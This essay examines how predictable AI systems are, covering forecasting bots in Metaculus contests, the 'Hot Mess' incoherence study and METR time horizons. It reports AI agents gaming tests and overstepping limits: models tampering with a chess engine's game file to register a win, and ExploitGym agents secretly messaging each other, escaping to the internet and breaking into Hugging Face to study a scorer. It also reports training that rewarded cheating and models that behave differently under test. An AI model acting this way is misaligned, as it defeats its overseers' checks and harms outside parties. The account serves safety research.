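Someone who saw only the first four rows would have expected the Pros to win comfortably again in 2026, since the bots showed no sign of progress and, if anything, a slight decline. But the bots of spring 2026 used newer models and more elaborate research software, so the earlier bots' scores were out of date, much as AlphaGo's games against Fan Hui were when Lee Sedol relied on them. An expert's average score is predictable only while her ability stays about the same, and AI forecasters change much faster than people do.

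Within a season, past scores were more useful. Metaculus picks its bot team by results on questions that the Pros don't answer, then compares the teams on different questions, so the selection is a forecast of which bots will do well. This worked well in summer 2026, when the top ten bots scored −0.26 as a team and all 274 bots scored −12.08. Past scores evidently separate good forecasters from mediocre ones, but they are much worse for ranking the good ones. *FutureEval Spring Results* gives average scores from 13.2 to 18.9 for the ten leading bots, with confidence intervals about 8.5 points wide, and concludes that none of them clearly stood out.

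Individual answers were even less predictable. In spring the Pros did better than the bots on 64 per cent of the 99 shared questions, yet the two teams' averages were nearly level because many of the bots' wins were by larger margins. A person who knew only how often the Pros won could have learned almost nothing about the size of the gap between the teams.

An outsider can also predict a forecasting bot's answer by running a copy with the same program, news and settings, as the club player could with Deep Blue. Companies that build forecasting bots do something similar when they rerun a bot on a past question with a snapshot of old data to see how a change in its instructions would have altered the forecast. But a copy may not give the same number. Metaculus's own bots typically forecast each question five times and submit a combination of the results, which would be pointless if every run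 agreed.

### The first AI win of a Metaculus Cup

On 5 September 2026, an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, the Hindustan Times reported. Other AIs came second and fifth, and people came third and fourth. Hundreds of entrants had forecast events such as changes in the price of Brent crude oil and the spread of a hantavirus outbreak. Those whose forecasts stayed closest to the truth for longest earned the most points.

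By then it was fairly predictable that some AI would do well. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines*, a blog post whose author works with the forecasting company Preseen, noted while the Cup was still running that AIs held first place and four other places in the top ten. It was much harder to predict which AI would win. Preseen had come third in the spring Cup but missed the top five in the summer. Jeffrey Liang built the winning bot, by his own estimate in less than 150 hours and for a couple of thousand dollars. It beat four start-ups that had raised more than $15 million between them, so ranking the entrants by funding would not have predicted the winner.

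The post describes Cup results as closer to exhibition matches than to strict head-to-head contests. Ranks also depend heavily on who takes part and how much. In the spring 2026 Cup, one of Metaculus's own bots came 33rd of 1,130 entrants, in the top 3 per cent. It was also 33rd among the 54 who had forecast more than three-quarters of the questions, which put it below the middle of that group. An outsider predicting the bot's rank in the next Cup would have to know which of the two groups it was being ranked against.

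### When the questions change

An expert's track record measures her accuracy only on the kind of question she has been answering. *AI forecasting in 2026* describes an AI system that scored 0.0934 on 177 past Metaculus questions, against 0.0952 for the human crowd (lower is better). The system's forecasts were recalibrated, while the crowd's were not, and without recalibration the system scored 0.0999, worse than the crowd. Another researcher informally tried the system on different questions and could not reproduce the result. The system may also have seen information from after the events, which is a risk in any test on questions whose answers are already known.

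A small change in a question's wording can make an AI forecaster less accurate. "Will the party win the election?" is an ordinary question, while "If the party wins, how much more likely is a stock market crash?" is a conditional one. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, from November 2026, reports that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. When the article was written, experts still thought AI systems were weaker than the best superforecasters on conditional questions, though the two were level on ordinary ones. Decision-makers often need answers to conditional questions, and they would be wrong to assume that a bot's published score applies to those.

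A bot that keeps the same model gradually loses accuracy as its knowledge ages. On one benchmark, accuracy on true-or-false questions fell by 21.5 per cent over four years, and searching for recent news recovered only part of the loss. The Metaculus Cup covers about four months, so its results can't show who would forecast best over several years. Yann Riviere, a forecaster at the AI company Mantic, thinks that people still forecast better over that span, but competent AI forecasters have not existed long enough to test this.

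Beyond some range, forecasting skill stops helping. Weather forecasts become no better than chance after about 15 days because the atmosphere is chaotic. If a calibrated forecaster has to give the probability of rain on a particular day next year, she can only give b, the frequency of rain at that time of year. Anyone with the climate tables can therefore predict her estimate, and her expected Brier score is b(1 − b) however skilled she is.

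## AI agents under test: when the real aim is not the stated one

An outsider can be fairly sure what a skilled chess player or tournament forecaster is trying to do, because the rules of chess define a win and forecasting tournaments reward accuracy. An AI agent is a language model that can run commands and work through a long task on a computer. Its aim is harder to determine, because an outsider usually knows only its instructions. A known aim is one of the four conditions for forecasting an outcome, and tests in 2025 and 2026 showed that instructions can be a poor guide to an agent's aim. "Aim" here means the result that an agent's actions tend towards, and implies nothing about feelings or awareness.

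Yudkowsky (2015), in *Cognitive uncontainability*, described a novice playing against a strong chess program. She can't imagine everything the program might do on the board, so it is cognitively uncontainable within the game. In the wider world it is cognitively containable, since she knows it won't knock over the board. She can be sure of this without knowing the program's aim, because a chess program only outputs moves. Even a program designed to avoid defeat by any means would have no way to knock over the board.

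Yudkowsky added that every game and every computer is part of a much more complicated world. A machine playing noughts and crosses could pay a bystander to punch its human opponent if it could turn its circuits into a radio and get onto the internet. This is fanciful for a noughts-and-crosses program, but a language model with access to a computer can do many things besides make moves, so the novice's reason for confidence no longer applies.

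### Told to beat a chess engine

In early 2025 Palisade Research, an organisation that studies the risks of AI, told seven language models to win a game against the chess engine Stockfish. None of them could realistically win by playing chess. According to Fortune (2025), the models played Black and entered their moves through a command line, which also let them do other things on the computer. TIME (2025) reports that each model could reason in a text box before it moved, and that the researchers could read this reasoning.

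Palisade ran hundreds of trials with each model. OpenAI's o1-preview tried to tamper with the game in 37 per cent of its trials, and DeepSeek's R1 in 11 per cent. Both were among the first language models trained with large-scale reinforcement learning, in which a model learns to solve problems by trial and error. The other five (o1, o3-mini, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and QwQ-32B-Preview) never tried it without a hint from the researchers. In a game it was losing, o1-preview reasoned that its task was to win, "not necessarily to win fairly in a chess game". It then altered the stored position, and Stockfish resigned.

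In the runs with tampering, it was right to forecast that the agent would try to register a win, but wrong to forecast that it would try to win by playing chess. The tampering usually failed. It worked for o1-preview in 6 per cent of all trials, or about one in six of its attempts to tamper, and never for R1.

Someone who looked only at playing strength would have predicted that Stockfish would win every game, and would have been right about o1-preview some 94 per cent of the time. But they would have been far too confident if they had put o1-preview's chance of a recorded win at one in a thousand. They would have expected one such win in a thousand games, when at the actual rate there would be about sixty.

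Superior ability does not explain the surprise, because o1-preview was much weaker at chess than its opponent and any competent programmer could have altered the file.

Critics of the experiment objected that the instructions invited the model to look around the computer before playing, and didn't forbid changing files or mention a tournament or a measurement of skill. Programmers edit saved positions for innocent reasons, such as checking how an engine behaves when it is losing. And since no model could beat Stockfish at chess, any model that won would look like it had cheated. The Decoder also reports that the prompt asked the model to win against a "powerful" engine, and that the researchers thought this one word was enough to make o1-preview change the game files.

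Palisade's researchers replied that everyone knows the rules of chess, and that most of the models left the files alone under the same instructions. They later tested o3, a newer OpenAI model, which tampered even more often than o1-preview. It still did so when they removed the invitation to look around or the word "powerful".

The critics seem right that "cheating" is a loaded word for what happened, but their objection strengthens the result for a forecaster. If the instructions could fairly mean either "play chess well" or "get a win recorded", the forecaster could not have learned the aim from reading them, or predicted that o1-preview would often act on the second meaning and o1 never would.

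### The break-in at Hugging Face

The instructions were much clearer in ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can attack software, which OpenAI ran in July 2026. Each task gives an agent a program with a particular flaw, which the agent has to use to obtain hidden text. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that agents were told to use only the intended flaw and warned that any other method would fail. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt at Redwood Research, which works on AI safety.

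OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone, with some of its usual safeguards off to measure their full ability. About 1,200 of them found a way to leave each other messages on an internal service that was supposed only to supply them with software. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. About 700 helped break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. About 95 per cent of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model, and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

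In Wijk and colleagues' view, the agents wanted to fool an automatic scorer that they believed would check their transcripts. Within hours of setting up their message board, the agents had worked out how to produce the hidden text for any task without carrying out the attack. But they had read the academic paper on ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would look at how they got the text. They hoped that records of other runs, stored at Hugging Face, would help them learn how the scorer worked. By contrast, Fortune (2026) described the motive in July as getting the answers, and OpenAI's technical report on the incident also describes agents trying to cheat by finding solutions.

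They were wrong about the scorer. As far as Wijk and colleagues could establish, OpenAI used no such check, so any agent could have got full marks by submitting the text it already had.

To predict what the agents would do, an observer needed to know their beliefs as well as their aim. An observer who knew only that they wanted to pass and what the real scoring rules were would have forecast that they would submit the text and stop. Similarly, a driver who wrongly thinks a bridge is closed will take a route that surprises a passenger with an up-to-date map. The passenger may not care, since she still reaches the airport, but the agents' detour mattered more because it went through another company's servers.

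Wijk and colleagues had good evidence for their interpretation. They drew on about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning, and their account explains why agents that already had the hidden text kept looking. But they spent only six days on site and left most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the attack. They warn that it made mistakes they were slow to catch, that it tended to adopt the viewpoint of whichever agent it was reading about, and that they can't rule out deliberate deception. Each account of the motive may be true of some of the 700 agents involved.

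Even the broader forecast, that each agent would try to pass its own task, was sometimes wrong. Some agents ran experiments that put their own task at risk so that others could learn about the scorer. Many of them had little to lose, because they had little budget left or believed they had already disqualified themselves. But one agent with a very large budget left agreed to end its run early after others pressed it to. Wijk and colleagues describe the agents as generally inclined to help their peers, which nothing in the task would have suggested.

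Nobody knows whether the agents would eventually have got their passes. Early on 12 July a large share of them stopped at the same moment, probably because an outside process shut them down. The incident is therefore much better evidence of the means they chose than of whether they were capable enough to succeed.

### What an observer could have foretold

An observer who knew only the instructions on 7 July could have forecast that the agents would try to pass, but almost nothing about Hugging Face. If she had also read the ExploitGym paper, she would have known its estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the programs were impossible to attack in the intended way. The agents could not succeed at those tasks by the permitted route, though perhaps they could by others.

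From that, she could have predicted where to expect trouble. OpenAI found that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model. These made up 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents allowed to reason for longer were also more likely to join in.

She would have learned much more from OpenAI's records. On 8 May, during training, an agent that couldn't open some linked files tried and failed to reach the internet through the internal software service. By 13 May agents were leaving each other notes there, and one had searched Hugging Face for a missing file. Before the end of the month, agents had reached the internet. In late June agents taking the ExploitGym test took control of the service, and on 4 July they crashed it through heavy use. OpenAI closed the routes it had found and restarted its cyber tests on 7 July. By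 the next day agents were exchanging messages again.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several signs of this kind that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. OpenAI accepts that some could have triggered an earlier response, and says the leaders responsible for incidents did not realize at the time how significant the agents' messages were.

So by 7 July an observer with all the records could have forecast that some agents would use this service to communicate and to get out. That is a fairly specific forecast about means, and it required only a list of what similar agents had done in the previous two months, not insight into a superior mind. Hindsight makes the list look more informative than it was. To know how much the May episodes should have raised the odds of a serious break-in, we would need to count the similar episodes that weren't followed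 by one.

The records would not have revealed the scale of the attack, the weaknesses the agents would find, or their mistake about the scorer. One of the three investigators started by assuming that a few agents had broken out separately and gone to Hugging Face for the answer keys. She had to abandon both assumptions after the attack was over.

Yudkowsky calls an agent *strongly* uncontainable when its strategies depend on facts that people don't know, so that they wouldn't recognise a winning plan if they saw it. His example is someone in the eleventh century looking at a sketch of an air conditioner. The agents fell well short of this standard. They used software flaws that nobody had reported, but a security engineer who read a description of those flaws would have seen at once what they made possible.

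### How exactly the aim must be known

A small mistake about an agent's aim may not affect a forecast while the agent is weak. For example, a farm might have two fields and four units of water a day, with one unit going to the first field and three to the second. The owner's benefit is the product of the two amounts, initially 3. She puts an AI system in charge of the valves. One observer thinks the system is trying to increase her benefit, and another thinks it is only trying to get water to the first field.

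If the system can move just one unit, both observers forecast two units for each field and a benefit of 4. If it can move all the water, the first observer still forecasts two units for each field, but the second forecasts four for the first field, none for the other, and a benefit of zero. The observers disagreed from the start, but their forecasts didn't differ until the system could move more water.

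*Unpredictability and the Increasing Difficulty of AI Alignment for Increasingly Intelligent AI* argues that a trained system's aim will probably differ somewhat from what people wanted, either because training rewarded the wrong thing or because the system learned something other than what training rewarded. The paper relies on a result by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), who showed that, under plausible assumptions, a system that optimizes hard enough for a measure covering only some of what people value will eventually leave them worse off, with no limit to the harm. A weak system may never optimize that hard, so people have to predict a system's aim more accurately as it becomes more capable.

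The required accuracy can grow quickly. If two ships leave the same point on courses that differ by one degree, they are about 17 metres apart after one kilometre and about 17 kilometres apart after a thousand. To be only 17 metres apart after a thousand kilometres, their courses would have to differ by no more than about a thousandth of a degree.

The argument is weak because it attributes everything to ability, when the range of options matters at least as much. Stockfish has become much stronger without anyone needing to know its aim more exactly, because it can still only choose chess moves. The two forecasts for the farm diverge because the system can reach more of the water. For language models, though, ability and options tend to grow together, since an agent that gets better at finding software flaws gains new options each time it finds one.

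A forecast can also be right despite a mistake about the aim if it concerns a step that several aims share. Agents looking for answers and agents studying the scorer both had a reason to break into Hugging Face, so OpenAI's account of the motive and that of Wijk and colleagues lead to the same forecast of the break-in. The two accounts lead to different forecasts of when the agents would stop. An agent that wanted only the answers would have stopped once it had them. One agent that had handed out hundreds of assignments on the message board seems to have lost interest only when others found no link between Hugging Face's systems and the test.

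### Learning the aim from past results, or training it

The best reply to the argument about precision is that people can infer an agent's aim from its past behavior, or train the agent to have the aim they want, instead of relying on its instructions.

Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, in an essay on predicting AI systems, doubt that either avoids the problem. They accept that nobody needs to predict a system's every action, but they think that claims to know its aim usually assume the forecast they are supposed to support. If an aim is just a summary of what a system tends to do, using it to predict what the system will do is circular. If it is something the system picked up in training, people can't be sure what that was. In their example, a robot learns to find a red square in a maze. Given red paint in the outside world, it might cover the ground with it, because it had actually learned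 to prefer red ground. They say that an aim engineers built in directly would solve the problem, but they see no prospect of this in the systems most likely to become generally intelligent.

The charge of circularity seems too strong. Kasparov's record is also just a summary of what he has done, and it is good evidence about his next game. The real difficulty is that the robot's two possible aims lead to the same behaviour in every maze, so no number of successful runs can tell them apart. Researchers could tell them apart before releasing the robot by testing it in a room with a pot of red paint.

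Before o1-preview's release, OpenAI's testers had seen it exploit a flaw in the company's systems to get round a test challenge, TIME reports. Palisade's researchers expected it to do similar things elsewhere, and it did so in the chess experiment. The warning signs in May and June would have supported the same kind of inference about Hugging Face. Such inferences fail if an agent behaves differently when it recognises a test, a problem that is more likely with more capable agents.

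Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also argue more generally that no intelligent agent can be certain what it will conclude from thinking something over until it has done the thinking. They conclude that no simple procedure can predict whether an agent's choices would be safe, because a clever enough agent could apply the procedure to itself and know the answer in advance. But someone who hasn't yet decided what to cook for dinner can already be confident that she won't serve something inedible, even if she can't be certain because she might conceivably think of a reason to. An outcome forecast can be useful without being certain, as long as its probability is high enough and well founded.

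Training pushes an agent's aims towards whatever it actually rewards. OpenAI describes an agent that had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. The agent found a way to copy the original, and the training process rewarded it for doing so. OpenAI reviewed the training that led to the research model and found that cheating became more common as the training went on. The overall rate of unauthorised communication between agents stayed fairly level, but the rate of more serious cases rose sharply.

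Two other proposals would make an exact aim less necessary: building agents that accept correction, and building agents that treat people's wishes as unknown and keep learning about them. According to *Unpredictability and the Increasing Difficulty of AI Alignment for Increasingly Intelligent AI*, neither removes the need for prediction. The first gives people several attempts at choosing the right aim, and the second still requires a forecast that the agent will learn what people want. But several attempts would help a great deal. The farm's owner could check her fields after each unit of water and stop the system when both fields had two units, even if she never learned its aim.

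### Whether newer models do it less

The chess experiment shows no steady trend across models, though newer ones would be expected to exploit their tests less often if developers were getting better at training aims. The successor to o1-preview, o1, did not tamper with the game, but the later o3 tampered more than either. The figures are also rough. Jeffrey Ladish, Palisade's director, told TIME that developers often change their models without telling users. The tampering rate for o1-preview fell during the research, possibly because OpenAI had tightened its guardrails, and Palisade left out the higher early figures. Palisade also thinks it underestimated the rate for R1, whose service was overloaded at the time.

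A summary of METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)* (2026) says that at least 16 per cent of successful runs on tasks of eight hours or more involved cheating. At that rate, an agent that appeared to pass half of the tasks would have passed at most 42 per cent of the tasks honestly. We can't compare this figure with Palisade's to find a trend, because it is a share of successes on long tasks, while Palisade's are shares of all attempts at a game that the models could hardly win.

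How people deploy a model may matter more than how new it is. After the break-in, OpenAI built a test of how often a model attacks systems outside its task during ExploitGym. In preliminary experiments, the rate could fall to less than a hundredth when the model had the instructions and software that OpenAI gives to customers' versions. If the same reduction had applied to the 1,200 agents on the message board, at most a dozen would have remained. The number might have been even lower, since most of the agents joined only because others had already started the board.

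## The "Hot Mess" experiments: do more capable models give more predictable results?

The agents that broke into Hugging Face were hard to forecast partly because their instructions did not reliably show their aim. Even when the aim is clear, a language model can solve a problem on one run and fail on the next, because it usually draws each word at random from a set of probabilities. Forecasting the outcome therefore requires knowing how much results vary between runs, and whether they vary less as models improve.

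In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) gave models the same questions many times to see how consistent the results were. The research began in a fellowship programme at Anthropic, the developer of Claude. The researchers wanted to know whether very capable AI would fail by consistently pursuing a goal nobody intended, or by being a "hot mess" whose actions serve no goal. Someone who knew the unintended goal could predict the first kind of failure, but not the second. If results became less consistent as models improved, this would count against the claim that a smarter agent's outcomes are easier to predict.

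The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and several sizes of Qwen3, a family of open models. All of these models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. The tests date from summer 2025, so none of the models is recent. Two of the tasks were the multiple-choice exams GPQA, on graduate-level science, and MMLU, on general knowledge. In SWE-bench, models worked as agents to fix 500 real software bugs, and automatic unit tests showed which parts of each fix worked. Other questions were about safety, such as whether a model would accept changes to its training objectives. The researchers generally collected at least 30 answers per question.

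### Bias, variance and incoherence

Statisticians split average error into a consistent part and a variable part:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the distance between the average result and the right one, and variance measures how widely the results scatter around their average. Hägele and colleagues define incoherence as the share of error that comes from variance:

incoherence = total variance / total error,

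where both totals run over all the questions. If a model makes exactly the same mistakes on every run, its incoherence is zero.

Suppose a model passes a unit test on a fraction p of its runs, and we count a pass as 1 and a failure as 0. The average error is 1 − p, the squared bias is (1 − p)², and the variance is p(1 − p). Incoherence is the variance divided by the error, which is p. A test that the model passes on 27 of 30 runs therefore has an incoherence of 90 per cent, and one that it passes on 3 of 30 has an incoherence of 10 per cent. Over a set of equally weighted tests, incoherence is the probability that a randomly chosen failure would have been a pass if the model had started again.

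The main results for multiple-choice questions use a logarithmic measure of error, but a multi-option version of the Brier score gave a similar pattern. With the Brier score, a model that guesses evenly among four answers has a squared bias and a variance of 0.75 each. Its incoherence is only 50 per cent because the average of its guesses is also far from the right answer.

The SWE-bench measure depends only on outcomes, so two runs can produce completely different code and still count as identical if they pass the same tests. Actions and outcomes are harder to separate in the exams, where a model that alternates between two wrong answers adds to the variance even though it is wrong every time.

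### A better model can be more incoherent

Variance is more informative to a forecaster than incoherence is. Someone who knows that a model passes a test with probability p can expect a Brier score of p(1 − p), which is the variance. The table compares two imaginary models on 100 unit tests.

| | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| Tests it always passes | 40 | 80 |
| Tests it passes half the time | 40 | 20 |
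| Tests it never passes | 20 | 0 |
| Squared bias | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| Variance | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Total error | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Incoherence | 25 per cent | 50 per cent |

The large model is twice as incoherent, but its results are easier to predict. A forecaster who knows the pass rate for every test can expect a Brier score of 0.05 for the large model and 0.10 for the small one. A forecaster who knows only the average pass rates, 90 and 60 per cent, can expect 0.09 and 0.24. But it is harder to say which tests the large model will fail. Half of the small model's failures come from 20 tests that it never passes, so the forecaster can name them in advance. The large model's failures all come from tests that it passes half the time.

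*The Hot Mess of AI* drew criticism for using "incoherence" in this sense. *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a blog post, describes a hypothetical model whose errors are tiny but contain a thousand times more variance than bias. Its incoherence would be close to 100 per cent, though it would hardly ever go wrong. The post adds that a broken model that always gives the same answer would count as perfectly coherent. Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, an Anthropic researcher who worked on the paper, accepted the point about the broken model but thought the first model would still be reassuring, because any wrong goal it pursued would not stay the same between runs or over time.

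Sohl-Dickstein's answer concerns how a model fails, but an outcome forecast also depends on how often it fails. In their revised blog post, Hägele and colleagues use the term "error incoherence" and explain that it describes what errors look like, not how frequent they are. The abstract of *The Hot Mess of AI* on the website of ICLR, a machine-learning conference, still has just "incoherence". In a reply, the research team conceded that readers may take "coherence" to mean other things, such as making few errors or making related errors within a single run.

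Another reader pointed out that varied behaviour can be a good strategy. The best strategy in rock-paper-scissors is to choose at random, and a measure that treats all variation as error would penalise it. This objection is weaker for SWE-bench, where writing different code each time doesn't count against a model.

The critical post also complains that the paper assumes away deceptive schemers, meaning models that behave well under observation while pursuing some other goal. Sohl-Dickstein replied that a schemer fits the definition, since it would consistently bring about a result nobody wanted, so its errors would be mostly bias. The definition does cover schemers, but the bias would appear only in runs where the model acted on its hidden goal, so thirty runs of an exam would not reveal it.

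### Longer reasoning goes with less consistent failures

The clearest finding is that incoherence rose with the length of a model's reasoning, for all the main models and tasks. Hägele and colleagues sorted the questions by the average amount of reasoning that a model wrote, divided them into equal groups, and calculated incoherence for each group. On SWE-bench, where they counted actions instead of words, o3-mini began with the lowest incoherence and had the steepest rise. On GPQA, Qwen3 models of different sizes had nearly the same incoherence at each reasoning length, even though the larger models answered more questions correctly.

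Hägele and colleagues asked Sonnet 4 a safety question about being disconnected, and the model switched between the two possible answers on almost every run. They chose this question because its variance was among the highest, so it isn't typical, but nobody could have confidently predicted the answer on any single run.

One critic called the finding trivial, because models reason for longer on harder questions and make more mistakes on them. But more mistakes do not necessarily mean more incoherence. If a harder set of unit tests lowered the pass rate on every test from 80 to 40 per cent, incoherence would also fall from 80 to 40 per cent. A rise in incoherence means that the model might have avoided a larger share of its failures on another run.

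Difficulty could still explain the rise in another way, so Hägele and colleagues also compared runs on the same question. They split each question's runs at the median length and found much higher incoherence in the longer half, though the two halves had similar accuracy. Another critic objected that some questions may have one answer that a short argument can support and several that a long argument can support. Longer runs would then reach more varied answers because of the question, whichever model answered it.

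This experiment can't rule that out. Sohl-Dickstein called the link between task length and incoherence extremely robust, but that link is a correlation. When the researchers gave models a larger reasoning budget, incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. Unusually long reasoning therefore looks more like a symptom of trouble than a cause. Either way, if a run has gone on much longer than usual for that question, a forecaster can put less trust in a prediction of how it will end.

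A third objection is that incoherence groups together failures with different causes. An agent may lose track of an instruction it read much earlier, fail to look up a fact that a single query would have found, or consider everything relevant and still choose badly. To separate these causes, the reader who raised the objection proposed repeating the lost instruction just before the decision and giving the agent a way to ask for information, then seeing which failures disappeared. He expected lost instructions to explain most of the incoherence in long runs, but had not yet tested this. The distinction matters to a forecaster because an agent that never looks something up may fail in the same way every time, which would count as bias.

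### Larger models

To study the effect of model size, Hägele and colleagues grouped MMLU questions by difficulty, measured by how long the largest Qwen3 model, with 32 billion parameters, reasoned about them. Larger models were more accurate in every group and improved fastest on the hardest questions. Incoherence fell with size on easy questions but rose on the hardest, though the researchers describe this rise as noisy. Bias fell at about the same rate in all groups, but variance fell much more slowly on hard questions, so it made up a growing share of the remaining error on them.

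That pattern is compatible with more predictable results. Hägele and colleagues say both bias and variance drop as models grow, so the incoherence of the larger models doesn't mean their answers vary more. Part of the fall in incoherence on easy questions might come from mistakes in the exam. The calculations treat every official answer as correct, so a model that gave the true answer on every run to a question with a wrong official answer would appear consistently biased.

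Two other model families, Gemma 3 and Llama 3, gave broadly similar results on MMLU, except that Llama 3's incoherence did not trend upwards on the hardest questions. The critical post's author thought the abstract was selective because Gemma 3 became less incoherent with size on four of the five groups of questions. Sohl-Dickstein replied that the overall conclusion depends on how much weight each experiment gets. In his summary, greater intelligence does not consistently reduce incoherence, and the revised blog post also calls the relationship inconsistent.

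Two further pieces of evidence point more clearly towards greater incoherence. For the first, Hägele and colleagues trained small transformers (the kind of network behind language models), with between 47,000 and 5 million parameters, to imitate a program that finds the lowest point of a bowl-shaped surface in four dimensions by moving downhill in steps of fixed length. The networks learned to predict each step. The researchers then let each network take 2,048 steps on its own from each of 4,096 starting points, and measured how far from the lowest point it finished. Larger networks finished closer, but their bias fell much faster than their variance. The researchers think the networks learned the right target sooner than they learned to reach it reliably.

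The post's author objected that the small networks missed the target because they lacked ability, which reveals little about a capable system with the wrong goal. Sohl-Dickstein replied that measured trends have often carried over from toy systems to large models, and that he trusts them more than thought experiments. The experiment is also limited as evidence about forecasting outcomes, because the networks always chose the most probable next symbol, so a network started twice from the same point would finish in the same place. The variance comes from the different starting points, and anyone with a copy of the network could predict each result exactly.

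The other evidence is a small survey that Sohl-Dickstein ran in 2023. Four people listed 60 entities, including AI models, animals, famous people and institutions. Five others ranked the entities by intelligence, and six more ranked them by coherence, meaning how well each entity's behaviour fitted a single consistent set of goals. Entities that ranked higher on intelligence tended to rank lower on coherence. A reader suggested that this is because a more intelligent entity can pursue more goals, and more complicated ones. If so, the survey is evidence about whether an outsider can know a smarter agent's aim, but it doesn't show that the agent would fail to achieve it.

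Individual answers can also vary a lot even when the average is predictable. Hägele and colleagues cite research by Bui and others in which models that had identical accuracy and differed only in their random seed could disagree on 70 per cent of individual predictions. They also cite evidence that larger models tend to make more similar errors, even when different companies built them. Someone trying to predict one large model's mistakes might therefore learn something by running another.

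### Averaging and correcting mistakes

Combining several attempts can make results more predictable. Hägele and colleagues collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each GPQA question and averaged them in groups of up to 32. Variance fell in inverse proportion to group size, while bias stayed the same, as expected from theory. If the large model in the earlier table had a variance of 0.05 on one attempt, an average of ten attempts would have a variance of 0.005. Its total error would fall from 0.10 to 0.055, and its incoherence from 50 to 9 per cent.

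This works for exam answers, but in many real-world tasks an agent can't undo its first attempt and try nine more, so it has to correct its mistakes as it goes. An agent that gets each of 100 necessary steps right 99 per cent of the time, and can't repair a mistake, will finish the task only 37 per cent of the time. If it repairs nine mistakes out of ten, it will finish 90 per cent of the time. The friend's arrival at the airport is predictable for the same reason, since a driver who misses a turn can take another route and still get there in time for the flight.

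Hägele and colleagues give a theoretical reason to expect too little correction. A language model is a system that moves from state to state as it writes, and only a vanishingly small fraction of all such systems steadily pursue a fixed goal. Critics answered that only a vanishingly small fraction write grammatical English either, yet language models do because companies train them to. Sohl-Dickstein agreed and said his point was that developers have to work for every such property. We therefore can't infer from the argument how reliable a model will be after that work.

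### How long a task a model can finish

METR measures reliability more directly. A model's 50 per cent time horizon is the length of task it is expected to complete half the time, with length measured by the time a human expert needs. Its 80 per cent horizon is the length it is expected to complete four times out of five. METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), attributes the growth of these horizons mainly to greater reliability and ability to adapt to mistakes.

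To find the horizons, METR fits a curve to a model's successes and failures on its tasks, most of which involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. As Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains, the method is a logistic regression on the logarithm of the human time. In January 2026, METR (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.5 a 50 per cent horizon of 289 minutes, or 4 hours 49 minutes, on its original set of tasks. The model's 80 per cent horizon was only 27 minutes. A logistic curve through both points gives

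odds of success = (289/t)^0.585,

where t is the human time in minutes. For a five-minute task the odds are nearly 11 to 1, a probability of about 91 per cent. For a task of one hour the probability is 71 per cent, and for one of 24 hours it is 28 per cent.

The same curve gives a rough idea of how predictable a fixed task becomes as models improve. The table uses a one-hour task and assumes every model's curve has the slope calculated for Opus 4.5. The first four horizons come from METR's newer set of 228 tasks as of January 2026, before METR corrected a statistical mistake in March. The last comes from *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026).

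| Model | 50 per cent horizon | Chance of completing a one-hour task | Forecaster's expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 3.5 minutes | 16 per cent | 0.13 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 hour | 50 per cent | 0.25 |
| GPT-5 | 3 hours 34 minutes | 68 per cent | 0.22 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 hours 20 minutes | 73 per cent | 0.20 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | About 12 hours | 81 per cent | 0.15 |

Since Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the result of a one-hour task has become steadily easier to predict. But it was also fairly easy to predict for GPT-4, which would usually fail. As models become more capable, the outcome first becomes less certain, until success and failure are equally likely, and then becomes more certain. This later increase in certainty is gradual. Opus 4.6 has a horizon twelve times as long as Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, but it would still fail a one-hour task nearly one time in five.

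Tasks at the edge of a model's ability do not become more predictable as models improve, because the 50 per cent horizon is by definition the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. That length was a few minutes of human work for GPT-4 and is about a day and a half for Opus 4.6. People tend to give the newest models the hardest tasks they might manage, so they may not notice that models have become more reliable on the older tasks.

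### Knowing the task as well as its length

A forecaster who knows which task the model will get can often predict its success better than the curve does. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes GPT-5's results on tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, close to its horizon on the original set. It succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it passed the mixed tasks half the time, a forecaster who knew which third a task belonged to could expect a Brier score of 0.08, against 0.25 for one who knew only its length.

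These figures also fit poorly with the claim by Hägele and colleagues that errors on long tasks come mostly from variance. If a third of tasks always succeed and a third always fail, incoherence can't exceed about 17 per cent, whatever the success rate on the others. GPT-5 would have repeated most of its failures on these tasks.

The two measurements differ in ways that might explain this. METR scores a whole task as a success or failure, while the SWE-bench figures count separate unit tests. METR currently runs each task six times, which is too few to show that a model always fails, because a model with a 10 per cent chance of success would fail all six runs more than half the time. A model that fails a task every time may also just be unable to do it. The arithmetic counts this as bias, but it isn't evidence that the model has some other goal.

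### Where the measurements run out

The newest models are the hardest to measure, because METR can find a model's horizon only if the model fails some of the tasks. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already described the newer task set as nearly saturated. Lee reports that the confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, and quotes METR's David Rein: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." The human times are also uncertain, since in January METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and relied on estimates for the rest.

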